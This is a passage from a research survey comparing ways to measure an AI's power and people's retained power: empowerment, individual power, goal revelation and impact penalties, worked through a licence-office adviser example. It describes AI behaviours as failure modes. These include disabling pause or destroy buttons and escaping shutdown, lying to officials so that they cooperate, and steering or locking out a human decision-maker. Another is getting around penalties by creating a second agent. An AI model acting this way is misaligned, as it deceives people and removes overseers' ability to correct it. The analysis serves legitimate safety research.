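But empowerment gives trivial effects as much weight as serious ones. Klyubin and colleagues accept that an animal has more empowerment if it can produce a flash of light in the dark and see it, whether or not the flash is useful. If the AI in the licence office could also choose among 1,024 background patterns for the official's letters, its empowerment would rise from 2.32 to 12.32 bits. If a cap of 2 bits applied only to the choice of outcome, the office could comply either by removing the lock or by keeping it and never letting the AI recommend a refusal.

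Empowerment can be lower with a permanent lock than with a temporary one. Over ten applications, an AI with no lock can produce 4¹⁰ different histories of decisions, or 20 bits. If it can also make any application lapse without affecting the others, the figure rises to 23.2 bits. If making one application lapse also makes every later one lapse, the figure is only 20.4 bits, because the lock removes the AI's later options as well as the official's.

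The score also depends on how testers describe the outcomes. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand is different from turning it with the right. The two differ only if the description includes the hands. In the licence office, the AI with a lock scores 2.32 bits if testers record all five outcomes, 1.58 bits if they record only whether the application was granted, refused or lapsed, and 1 bit if they record only whether it lapsed.

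This dependence has limits. In a grid world that Salge and colleagues describe, letting the agent see a box raised its empowerment only if the agent could push the box. Adding details that the AI can't affect therefore doesn't inflate its score. Testers could also record only serious outcomes. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this kind of choice explicit with a "sensor" that selects which parts of the state count. That would deal with the background patterns, but testers would have to agree on what matters before measuring anything, and a measure in bits was supposed to avoid that.

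Long horizons cause a different problem because an agent with enough time to reach every state from anywhere has the same empowerment wherever it starts. Salge and colleagues note that the measure then can't be used to tell which situations offer more control. A cap on empowerment over a long period could also fail to distinguish a modest adviser from a dangerous one if both could eventually bring about every outcome on the list.

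The most serious objection is that a cap restricts good advice more than bad. An AI needs four recommendations, which take 2 bits, to meet four different purposes. With a cap of 1 bit it could use only two of them with full reliability, and an official who always followed it would make the right decision half the time. Steering the official towards one option takes far fewer bits. Suppose an AI can only recommend a full licence or stay silent, and the official chooses each of the four options equally often when it is silent. This AI has an empowerment of 0.56 bits, so the cap would allow it to recommend a full licence for every application. If it couldn't stay silent, its empowerment would be zero, and the official would still grant a full licence every time.

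## Measuring the power people keep

A rule could protect what people can do instead of limiting what an AI can do. The idea began as a way to build helpful machines, when several research groups trained assistants to maximise a person's empowerment. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from that person's actions to what happens next.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes an assistant designed to help a person without knowing their goal. In one test, a simulated person stood in the middle of a grid with a heavy block on each side, and only the assistant could move the blocks. An assistant that inferred the goal from the person's movements always succeeded when it had only two candidate goals, one of them correct. When it treated every square as a possible goal, it succeeded half the time, because it sometimes put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside the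 block and gave no further clues. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment always succeeded, although the person took 4.8 steps on average, nearly twice as many.

Du and colleagues also had 20 people play a spacecraft-landing video game with an AI copilot that shared the controls. Empowerment took too long to compute, so they rewarded the copilot for a simpler measure: the spread of places where the craft might end up under random controls. Players landed 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% of the time with one that lacked the extra reward. But when the extra reward had too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered.

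A hovering craft has more options than one that has landed. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, give a human example of this problem. A family that has a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant to make it harder for them to have one. Myers and colleagues' assistant maximises effective empowerment, which counts only the influence people have under their actual behaviour. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked, this assistant and a simulated partner scored 91, compared with 69 for an assistant that acted at random and 5 for Du and colleagues' method. Myers and colleagues also point out that changing a sign would turn their method into a tool for handicapping political opponents.

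More recent work applies the idea to language models that suggest computer code. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) reasoned that programmers have little influence over the result while they type predictable code, so they trained a model to write that code and stop where a real choice begins. In a study of 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often. This is good evidence for stopping at choices, but weaker evidence for empowerment as a measure, because the training only estimates how predictable the next stretch of text is.

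### Bystanders

An assistant that widens one person's options may narrow someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, which they revised in 2026, call this bystander disempowerment. They measure it by comparing the trained assistant with a reference assistant:

disempowerment = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant).

J is the sum of the bystander's effective empowerment over time, with later moments counting for less. The assistant disempowers the bystander if the difference is positive.

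Yang and colleagues tested this in grids of 25 squares, where a user and a bystander each walk towards a goal and boxes can block their way. When either reaches a goal, a new one appears elsewhere. The researchers generated 100 random layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. They trained one version of each assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. The reference assistant acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost power.

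| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

More capable assistants didn't always do more harm. When the assistant had to stand next to a box to move it, its objective made no significant difference. The objective mattered a great deal when the assistant could move any box, and mattered most when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to prevent it. The assistant that estimated the user's empowerment had less reason to do this because its estimate already assumed that the bystander moved at random.

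Some assistants disempowered the bystander without freezing anyone. One stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them didn't help the user.

The percentages depend heavily on the design. Every layout started the user where boxes could trap them, which gave the assistant plenty to rearrange. The estimates of empowerment looked only three steps ahead and assumed that everyone, including the assistant, moved at random. They therefore measure how confined the bystander was, but not how much the bystander could achieve given the assistant's actual behaviour. The percentages also depend on using a random assistant as the reference. A random assistant would sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident, so even an assistant that did nothing could count as disempowering.

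In another set of layouts, Yang and colleagues had the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. The bystander gained power in about half of the layouts where the original assistant had taken it away, but the user earned less reward.

### Power as the ability to attain goals

Empowerment counts every square the bystander could reach, wanted or not. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, instead start from a list of goals a person might have. For each goal g, C(g) is the probability that the person would attain it if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. Individual power is then

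I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the goals on the list and ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1. Someone who can reliably attain any one of k goals has log₂ k bits of power. The AI doesn't need to know which goal the person actually has. But it does need a model of how the person would behave with each goal, and this model can include mistakes, habits and false beliefs.

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms:

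- Power depends on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are, and adding an unattainable goal changes nothing. Together with two technical conditions, this means that each goal contributes separately to a sum.
- Making an easy goal more attainable and a hard goal less attainable by the same amount increases power. This favours reliability and requires ζ to be greater than 1.
- If every goal takes longer to attain, the ranking of situations by power stays the same. This is why the formula raises C to a fixed power.
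- If someone acts in two unrelated settings, their power in one adds to their power in the other. This is why the formula takes a logarithm. An official with 2 bits of power over licences and 2 bits over parking permits can attain any of 16 combinations, which is 4 bits.

The preference for reliability is the easiest to dispute. With ζ = 2, a person who can be sure of attaining either of two goals has 1 bit of power, while a person with a 50% chance of attaining any of four has 0 bits. With ζ = 1, both would have 1 bit. Someone whose only wish is hard to attain might reasonably object to a measure that rewards making easy goals easier even when this makes that wish harder to attain.

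Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2, partly because it makes power symmetric around zero. If four outcomes are equally likely whatever a person does, that person's power is −2 bits, while full control over the outcomes would give 2 bits. The choice of ζ is a convention, but some of their predictions depend on it.

If a rational person makes a single choice and each possible outcome is one of the goals, individual power with ζ = 1 is at least as large as empowerment. With a larger ζ, it is at least as large as a version of empowerment that deducts (ζ − 1) H(outcome | action), a penalty for whatever the action leaves to chance. The radio with the worn dial, which gives the right station half the time, has a capacity of 1 bit. A listener's individual power over it is 1 bit with ζ = 1 and 0 bits with ζ = 2. These bounds can fail for people who make mistakes, because mistakes lower individual power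 but not empowerment.

### How an AI that maximised human power would behave

Heitzig and Potham combine individual power across people and over time, giving extra weight to those with the least. They then work out what an AI would do if it usually chose actions that raised this total. Their earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), gives algorithms for computing such a total from a model of the world.

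An AI that maximised empowerment would offer people as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham's AI would stop at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how reliably the person picks the option they want. They present this limit as a way to avoid overwhelming people, but the menus can still be long. For example, an official with β = 3 picks the right option 87% of the time from a menu of four. With ζ = 2, the AI would offer 19 options, and the official would pick correctly only 53% of the time. The official's individual power would rise from 1.6 to 2.4 bits because the longer menu serves more goals, but an official whose goal was already on the short menu would be worse off.

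The prediction about confirmation is more reassuring. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, makes mistakes just as often when confirming, and has a discount factor of 0.99. C is then 0.89 if the AI obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once, and 0.958 if it asks twice, so the AI would ask once. It would also make binding commitments about how it will respond to orders, because people can plan better when they know what the AI will do.

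The AI would be less willing to let people switch it off. In Heitzig and Potham's model, it can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. A working pause button gives people a choice worth 1 bit, but they lose the AI's help whenever they press it. The AI keeps the button working only if the probability that people press it at any step, multiplied by the number of bits they would lose, is less than about 1. If its help is worth 10 bits, it would disable the button for anyone who would press it more than about one time in eleven. In most cases it would also disable the destroy button, because the loss would be permanent.

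So the more people depended on this AI, the less willing it would be to let them pause it. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume it might break down or turn against people, which would give it a reason to avoid creating dependence.

Heitzig and Potham also acknowledge that the AI might manipulate what people expect of each other. Suppose two officials would both benefit from sharing their files, but each refuses because they expect the other to refuse. An AI could falsely tell each of them that the other had agreed. Both would then share, and their individual power would rise because they could attain more of their goals. Heitzig and Potham haven't analysed such cases formally. They propose a penalty for false beliefs about how others will behave, but they also say it isn't clear that these effects are undesirable, because such effects occur only when they increase human power as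 the formula measures it. This is a serious weakness for anyone trying to limit illegitimate influence, because the formula rewards deception whenever it makes people more effective.

### From individual power to empowerment

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig connect the two measures through goal revelation, the mutual information between the goal a person holds and the course of events that follows. They prove that

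floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment.

Directed information is measured here from the person's actions to events. Empowerment is the maximum of this quantity over all the ways the person could act and respond, so directed information can't exceed it.

Goal revelation can't exceed directed information because a goal affects events only through what the person does. The difference between them is the influence of actions that the goal doesn't explain, such as random exploration. It is zero when a person's goal and situation fully determine what they do.

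To derive the floor, assume that the person holds one of N equally likely goals and that no course of events meets more than one of them. An observer watches what happens and guesses that the person wanted whichever goal was met. The guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds, so its average probability of being right is at least Σ C(g)/N. Since C is at most 1, raising it to the power ζ can't increase it, and the probability is therefore at least Σ C(g)^ζ/N, which equals 2^I/N. The observer is wrong with probability at most P = 1 − 2^I/N. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how much uncertainty can remain after guesses this accurate, which gives

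floor = log₂ N − h(P) − P log₂(N − 1),

where h(P) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability P. If P is greater than (N − 1)/N, the guesses may be no better than chance and the floor is zero. The floor rises with individual power, but individual power itself can be greater than empowerment, as in Heitzig and Potham's comparison.

None of these guarantees works in reverse, so high empowerment doesn't guarantee goal revelation. Suppose a person has three moves and four goals, each of which requires entering a different room. An assistant can either unlock the rooms or connect a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals. With the board, the person can flip one switch or wait at each move, so their empowerment is 3 log₂ 8 = 9 bits. With the rooms, they can enter any one of the four at any of the three moves, or none at all, which gives 13 possible histories, or 3.7 bits. An assistant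 that maximised the person's empowerment would connect the board, and the person would attain none of their goals. Adding more switches widens the gap without limit, so this is a strong objection to maximising empowerment wherever people can affect many things they don't care about.

High goal revelation doesn't guarantee success either. Suppose a device with two buttons does what its user wants 90% of the time and otherwise fails in the same way whichever button they press. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits, and with ζ = 1 the floor is 0.53 bits. If someone secretly swaps the wires, goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, because you can still tell from the result which button the user pressed. But the user now never gets what they want, and the floor is zero.

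Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 50,000 randomly generated situations, grouped into 1,000 sets of 50. In each situation a person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, and every outcome counted as a goal. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. Within a set, empowerment and goal revelation had an average rank correlation of 0.75 and were highest in the same situation 58% of the time. Goal revelation and the floor had a correlation of 0.62 and agreed on the best situation 42% of the time. Chance would give agreement about 2% of the time, so each measure is a useful guide to the others. But the simulation contained no irrelevant switches or swapped wires, so it didn't test either kind of failure.

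### The official's power in the four cases

In the licence office, the official's action is the decision they try to issue, and the course of events is the decision that takes effect. The table uses ζ = 2 and no discount, and none of the four purposes is met at the start.

| Case | Official's empowerment (bits) | Goal revelation (bits) | Individual power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERVING | 2 | 2 | 2 |
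| STEERING | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| SCRAMBLING | 2 | 2 | minus infinity |
| LOCKING, once the official is shut out | 0 | 0 | minus infinity |

The official's empowerment is 2 bits in the first three cases because the official could ignore the AI and issue any of the four decisions, and it changes only when the lock is in place.

Goal revelation is 2 bits when the decision shows what the official wanted, even if the decision is always wrong. It also depends on what counts as part of the course of events. If that included what the official told the AI, goal revelation would be 2 bits under STEERING too, because the official states the purpose openly.

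Individual power distinguishes SERVING from the rest. All four purposes are attainable under SERVING, so the sum is 4 and the power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Only one purpose is attainable under STEERING, so the power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. No purpose is attainable under SCRAMBLING or after a lockout, so the power is log₂ 0, which is minus infinity.

Heitzig and Potham avoid infinite values by requiring every state to meet at least one goal on the list. Adding the goal of leaving the application undecided for now, which is already met at the start, would raise the sum by 1 in each case and make the scores 2.32, 1, 0 and 0 bits.

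Individual power excludes irrelevant options only if the list of goals leaves them out. If the list included every combination of decision and background pattern as a separate goal, and the official could obtain any of them, the 1,024 patterns that inflated the AI's empowerment would also raise SERVING's score from 2 to 12 bits. Heitzig and Potham recognise this problem and suggest deriving the goals from the possible states of the world, but the score then depends on how finely the model divides those states.

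The scores also depend on how the official behaves. An official who had learned to correct for SCRAMBLING's pattern would have 2 bits of individual power, and one willing to ignore bad advice would also have 2 bits under STEERING. A low score may therefore reflect the official's reliance on the AI as much as the AI's conduct.

Oberman treats this reliance as the problem and defines a person's power as what they can guarantee whatever the adviser says. For each possible set of preferences, Oberman calculates the best result the person can secure if the adviser picks the worst possible messages. For example, an official who follows the AI 40% of the time can guarantee the right decision with probability 0.6. The official in the licence office always follows it, so that probability is zero even under SERVING.

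This reflects the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if that never happens. Oberman's measure would show the office that SERVING could turn into STEERING tomorrow, while individual power would show no problem until it did. But Oberman's measure doesn't distinguish a good adviser from a bad one, because it depends only on the worst the adviser could do. Oberman also avoids weighting the goals. Without weights, power is a set of values, and reducing it to one number requires choosing a particular set of preferences.

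### Monitoring a system in use

Records can't show how people would have fared with goals they didn't have, so individual power can't be read off them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a substitute that needs only two figures. Let p be the share of cases in which people attain the goal they are pursuing, and let q be the average share of all the listed goals that a case meets, intended or not. Then

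goal revelation ≥ p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The right-hand side measures how far people's success rate is from chance. The goals may overlap, but the formula assumes that people are equally likely to have each one.

In the licence office, each decision meets one purpose in four, so q is 0.25. The statistic is 2 bits under SERVING and 0 under STEERING. It would be 0.64 bits if officials got the right decision 70% of the time, and 0.21 bits if they got it 50% of the time. Under SCRAMBLING it is 0.42 bits, because never succeeding also differs from the 25% success rate expected by chance. Monitors must therefore check that p is greater than q before taking a high value as a sign that people have kept power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also advise against training an AI to raise the statistic, since this would corrupt it as a measurement.

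Someone also has to record what each person wanted, and an AI can influence what people want. If STEERING persuaded every official that bringing trade to the square was the only purpose worth having, every decision would meet its purpose. The statistic would rise to 2 bits, although goal revelation would still be zero because all the officials would have the same goal. Individual power would correctly stay at 0 bits, since an official with any other purpose would still fail. But if SERVING persuaded the officials in the same way, individual power would stay at 2 bits, because the AI would still have served any other purpose.

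*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with AI assistants, would count this kind of pressure as disempowerment because the paper looks at outcomes instead of capacities. In one of its examples, an assistant pressures someone writing a public comment into the view that economic needs should override environmental protection. By this standard, the person has lost power even though they can still submit a comment that reflects their own values.

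## Penalties on changes in attainable utility

Before anyone proposed measuring individual power, researchers had tried to design AI systems that would do their tasks and otherwise leave the world much as it was. Their main tool was the impact penalty, a deduction from an AI's reward based on how much its actions change the world. They hoped it would prevent harms that designers had forgotten to mention.

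Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the AI's objective as

U = u − μR,

where u is success at the task, R is the AI's impact, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. They measured impact against a world in which nobody had ever switched the AI on. One version of R would describe each possible world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and measure how far the AI shifts their probabilities. Only predictable shifts would count. If an AI serves a voter apricots instead of biscuits and this happens to swing a very close election, its impact is still low, because all sorts of minor events could have done the same.

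Advice was a problem from the start, because useful advice changes the world and a strict penalty would prevent the AI from giving it. Armstrong and Levinstein's simplest solution leaves the content of the message out of the penalty, R, which then discourages the AI only from acting in other ways. They warn that the message itself can still be very dangerous. An AI that influences people only through its messages would face no penalty.

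They also suggest judging advice by its results. Suppose an AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, and people later announce whether it beat all the others. R then compares only worlds where the announcement is positive, as it would be one time in a thousand if the stock were picked at random. The AI can make that success more likely, but everything else should look as it would after a lucky guess. This works only if people can recognise good advice afterwards. In the licence office, they would need to know what the official wanted.

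### From reachable states to attainable goals

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a more concrete measure. The reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is 1 if the agent is already there, less if it needs many steps, and 0 if it can never get there. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability compared with a baseline state:

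penalty = (1/N) Σ max(R(baseline; y) − R(current; y), 0),

where the sum runs over all N states y. A simpler penalty would only check whether the agent can still return to the baseline. But that penalty reaches its maximum after any irreversible step, so an agent that had broken one vase would lose nothing by breaking a hundred. Relative reachability grows with the damage.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it isn't supposed to pursue. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward it could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The no-op is the action of doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

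R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s),

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|,

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, no-op).

R(s, a) is the reward for the task. Dividing by SCALE makes the result independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. The weight λ loosely expresses how badly the designers think they may have misspecified the task.

The auxiliary goals can be random. Spilling paint on a factory floor obstructs every goal that needs a clean floor, so the penalty can reflect the spill even if nobody chose the goals with paint in mind. Turner and colleagues found that five random goals were enough to produce careful behaviour in a small grid world.

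### What to compare with, and which changes to count

Turner and colleagues tested their design choices in five grid worlds, each with a different mistake to avoid:

- Options: pushing a crate into a corner, from which the agent can't retrieve it.
- Damage: bumping into a person.
- Correction: disabling a switch that would turn the agent off.
- Offset: rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then putting it back to break.
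- Interference: stopping a pallet that is on its way to a person.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, full version | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
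| Inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Decreases only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| No look-ahead | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The last four rows each change one feature of the full version.

An agent with a starting-state baseline compares the present with the moment it began, which gives it a reason to prevent changes that have nothing to do with it. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a person is about to eat a dish of sushi at the end of a conveyor belt. Eating is irreversible, so the agent takes the sushi away. An AI in the licence office with this baseline could have a reason to stop officials from revising their own rules.

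An inaction baseline compares the present with a world in which the agent never acted. This removes the reason to interfere but creates a reason to undo useful work. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as an impact as long as it survives. The agent therefore collects its reward for rescuing the vase and then puts it back in danger. An adviser with this baseline might help an official grant a licence and then try to get it revoked.

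The full version uses a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized for the rescue once and gains nothing by reversing it. But some reversals are desirable. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in wind that will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and the penalty is the same whether or not it closes the door behind it.

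The stepwise baseline also includes past changes. For Oberman's driver, who gradually forgot how to navigate, an inaction baseline would be a driver who never had the assistant. A stepwise baseline starts from the driver's present skill, so if the penalty missed a loss when it happened, that loss will never be penalized. Doing nothing also isn't always safe. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car on a winding road crashes if the agent stops steering, so an agent with this baseline would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

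Comparing only one step ahead can miss delayed effects. In Correction, suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on. An agent that waits for one step can still disable the switch at the next, so a one-step comparison shows almost no difference between disabling it now and waiting. The penalty before scaling is 1, whereas comparing with an actual shutdown would give 250 at the researchers' discount factor of 0.996. The full version therefore assumes that the agent does nothing for several more steps in both cases before comparing them. In the licence office, this would matter for a recommendation that becomes final only after two days, because the AI could still replace it until then and a one-step comparison would show no impact.

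A penalty on decreases alone lets an agent become better able to do what its designers want, but it doesn't penalize the agent for escaping shutdown, because escape preserves abilities that the agent would otherwise have lost. Penalizing changes in both directions discourages escape, but it also discourages improvements, as Krakovna and colleagues note. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an AI that runs a chemical plant finds a free way to capture carbon dioxide, and the penalty discourages it from doing so.

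Whether a penalty measures changes in reachable states or in attainable goals seems to matter less than these other choices. In Krakovna and colleagues' sushi, vase and box tests, relative reachability and attainable utility both did well with the stepwise baseline. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability would pass all five of their tests if it used their baseline and counted changes in both directions.

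### Larger environments

These grids had only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test, a game in which patterns of living cells grow and die, and an agent causes side effects by disturbing patterns unrelated to its task. The paper concluded that both methods needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained agents with the penalty on four SafeLife tasks, using a single auxiliary goal that a neural network derived from random exploration. Side effects fell to 28%, 39%, 63% and about 75% of those of an agent trained without the penalty. On the task where they fell to 39%, the penalized agent also earned 11% more reward than the unpenalized one, but on the task where they fell to 63%, it earned less. This is fairly strong evidence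 that the method can work without a list of forbidden effects, at least when the side effects are physical damage.

Choosing the penalty weight λ remained difficult. In SafeLife, raising it far enough made the agent stop moving. A designer could start with a high value and lower it until the AI does something useful, but Armstrong and Levinstein had warned that the safe range might be very narrow or might not exist. The designer could lower λ a million times with no result and then skip past the safe range on the next step.

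*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that impact measures apply only to relatively simple environments, because they require the agent to observe the state of the world. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, presents the method as a way to reduce an agent's impact, not as a reliable way to stop the agent from seeking power.

### The penalty in the licence office

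Let the four auxiliary goals be "option 1 is adopted" to "option 4 is adopted", each worth 1, with no discounting. The no-op is waiting, which leaves the application open. While the AI waits, it could still get any option adopted, because the official follows every recommendation. Each goal therefore has a value of 1, and SCALE is 4.

If the AI makes a recommendation that nobody can take back, the recommended option keeps its value of 1 and the other three fall to 0, so the penalty is 3/4, or 0.75. If the AI locks the official out, all four values fall to 0 and the penalty is 1. A recommendation that can't be taken back scores 0.75 under SERVING, STEERING and SCRAMBLING, because the calculation doesn't include the official's purpose. If the AI can change its recommendation later, the score is 0 in all three cases.

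The penalty separates LOCKING from the rest, but only by a small margin. Suppose the AI earns a reward of 1 for closing an application in either way. It gains by recommending and loses by locking only if λ is between 1 and 1.33. With a thousand budgets to choose from, a recommendation would score 0.999, and λ would have to be between 1 and 1.001. The difference also depends on the list of goals. If designers added "the application lapses" as a fifth goal, recommending and locking would each rule out four of the five goals.

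Even so, the penalty handles locks better than the measures in bits. It applies to the action the AI is taking, so it needs no intervention distribution. A lock used on 1% of applications gets a penalty of 1 each time the AI uses it, whereas its specificity was only 0.08 bits. The penalty also reflects how long an effect lasts. With ten applications there are 40 goals, of which a lock on one application rules out 4 and a permanent lock rules out all 40. By contrast, a permanent lock gave the AI less empowerment than a temporary one.

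Measuring how well the agent can achieve different goals also shows which options disappear, while empowerment measures only how many remain. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that replaces the sushi on the belt with a vase. The agent might have as many options as before, in which case a penalty on lost empowerment would not capture the destruction of the sushi.

But someone has to choose the goals, and this choice matters as much as the choice of intervention distribution. If designers added a goal for each of the 1,024 background patterns on the official's letters, an irrevocable choice of pattern would rule out 1,023 of the 1,028 goals, while an irrevocable choice of licence would rule out only 3. Lindner and colleagues regard specifying the value of different effects as an open problem.

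The penalty also measures the AI's abilities, which can fall when a person's abilities rise. Suppose the AI explains the rules so well that the official always picks the right option without advice. The official then adopts each option in a quarter of cases whatever the AI does, so each goal's value falls from 1 to 0.25. The penalty for teaching the official is therefore 0.75, the same as for an irrevocable recommendation.

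### Does changing someone's mind count?

Suppose STEERING persuades the official that bringing trade to the square is the only purpose worth having. If the official follows every recommendation, the AI could still get any option adopted, so the penalty for this persuasion is zero.

The penalty does register persuasion when it changes how much the AI can achieve. Suppose a more sceptical official follows the AI 40% of the time and otherwise picks each option equally often. The AI can then get any given option adopted with probability 0.55. Winning the official's complete trust would raise this to 1, for a penalty of 0.82. Registering this change is an advantage of counting increases, but the penalty is the same whether the AI earns the trust with good advice or with flattery.

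One reply is to replace the four auxiliary goals with goals about people, one for each purpose, such as "the official wants to bring trade to the square". Persuasion that the AI couldn't reverse would then score 0.75, but so would an accurate report about noise that permanently settled the official's view. An AI persuasive enough to talk the official into any purpose and out again would get the lowest penalty, zero, because all four goals would remain attainable.

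Naiff and Goel (2023) argue more generally in *Low-impact agency* that a powerful enough agent can have a large impact and still keep its ability to achieve its goals. They also describe a loophole in penalties that discourage an agent from increasing its own abilities, as attainable utility preservation does. The agent can build a second agent, outside its control, that gains the abilities instead. It could also persuade a human to do its bidding, which is easier for an adviser than building another agent.

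Another reply is to use people's goals and measure how well those people can attain them. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli mention an existing method, empathic deep Q-learning, that preserves value for another agent in this way. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also objects that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. Its alternative limits harm to the person first and lets the AI pursue its task only within that limit. Yang and colleagues likewise argue that reachability can miss a person's loss of influence. Heitzig and Potham's individual power is in effect a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility, calculated for a person.

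In the licence office example, suppose that without the AI, the official would pick the right option half the time, whatever the purpose. Each of the official's four goals then has a baseline value of 0.5, and SCALE is 2.

| Case | AI's goals, any change | Official's goals, any change | Official's goals, decreases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERVING | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| STEERING | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| SCRAMBLING | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
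| LOCKING, when the AI uses the lock | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Switching to the official's goals doesn't help if the penalty counts changes in both directions, because SERVING improves the official's chances by as much as SCRAMBLING reduces them. The penalty distinguishes SERVING from SCRAMBLING only if it counts decreases alone, and that variant failed to stop an agent from disabling its off switch. A designer who wanted both kinds of protection would need two penalties, one on changes in the AI's abilities and one on losses of people's abilities. The second would require a model of how well the official would decide without help, and if that estimate was too low, the penalty would miss some of the harm.

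### Language-model agents and their tools

Nobody can calculate exact Q-values for an AI that writes emails and edits databases. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) therefore replaces them with scores from several overseers, which might be smaller AI models or simple safety checks. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for an action and their scores for a cautious default, such as deferring to a human.

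They also adjust λ during use:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α),

where α is the rate of bad outcomes the user will accept, η is a step size, and the loss is 1 after a bad outcome and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, each bad outcome raises λ by 0.095 and each good one lowers it by 0.005. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of bad outcomes stays at or below α, provided that a large enough λ makes the AI safe. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, the actual rates closely matched the targets. This largely solves the problem of choosing λ, but the guarantee covers only losses that someone observes. If nobody recognised STEERING's decisions as wrong, λ would keep falling.

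A penalty can also make agents less helpful. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies AI agents that do each other favours at the expense of a team that isn't present. Penalising harmful favours cut the harm rate in test cases designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the overall share of favours the agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%.

*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) also addresses reversibility, but replaces the penalty with labels that mark whether each tool only computes, reads data, makes a correctable change or does something irreversible. In 498 office tasks, a small language model took 94 irreversible actions without asking. After training on examples of correct behaviour, it took none, though the improvement carried over only partly to tools it hadn't seen.

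*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for a sequence of actions that would undo each proposed action. It scores the sequence from 0 to 1 by its weakest step and blocks the proposed action if the score is below 0.8. This improved performance in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and customer-service setting. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks, but the strongest models often did worse. One model's score on retail tasks fell from 0.383 to 0.173. These task-completion scores don't show how much harm the blocking prevented.

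In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) define five classes of reversibility, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). They classified 536 tools on 20 servers and put 115 of them in R4. These labels are drafts. One of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them with the help of AI suggestions, agreeing with 75 and rating 67 tools as harder to reverse than the draft label indicated.

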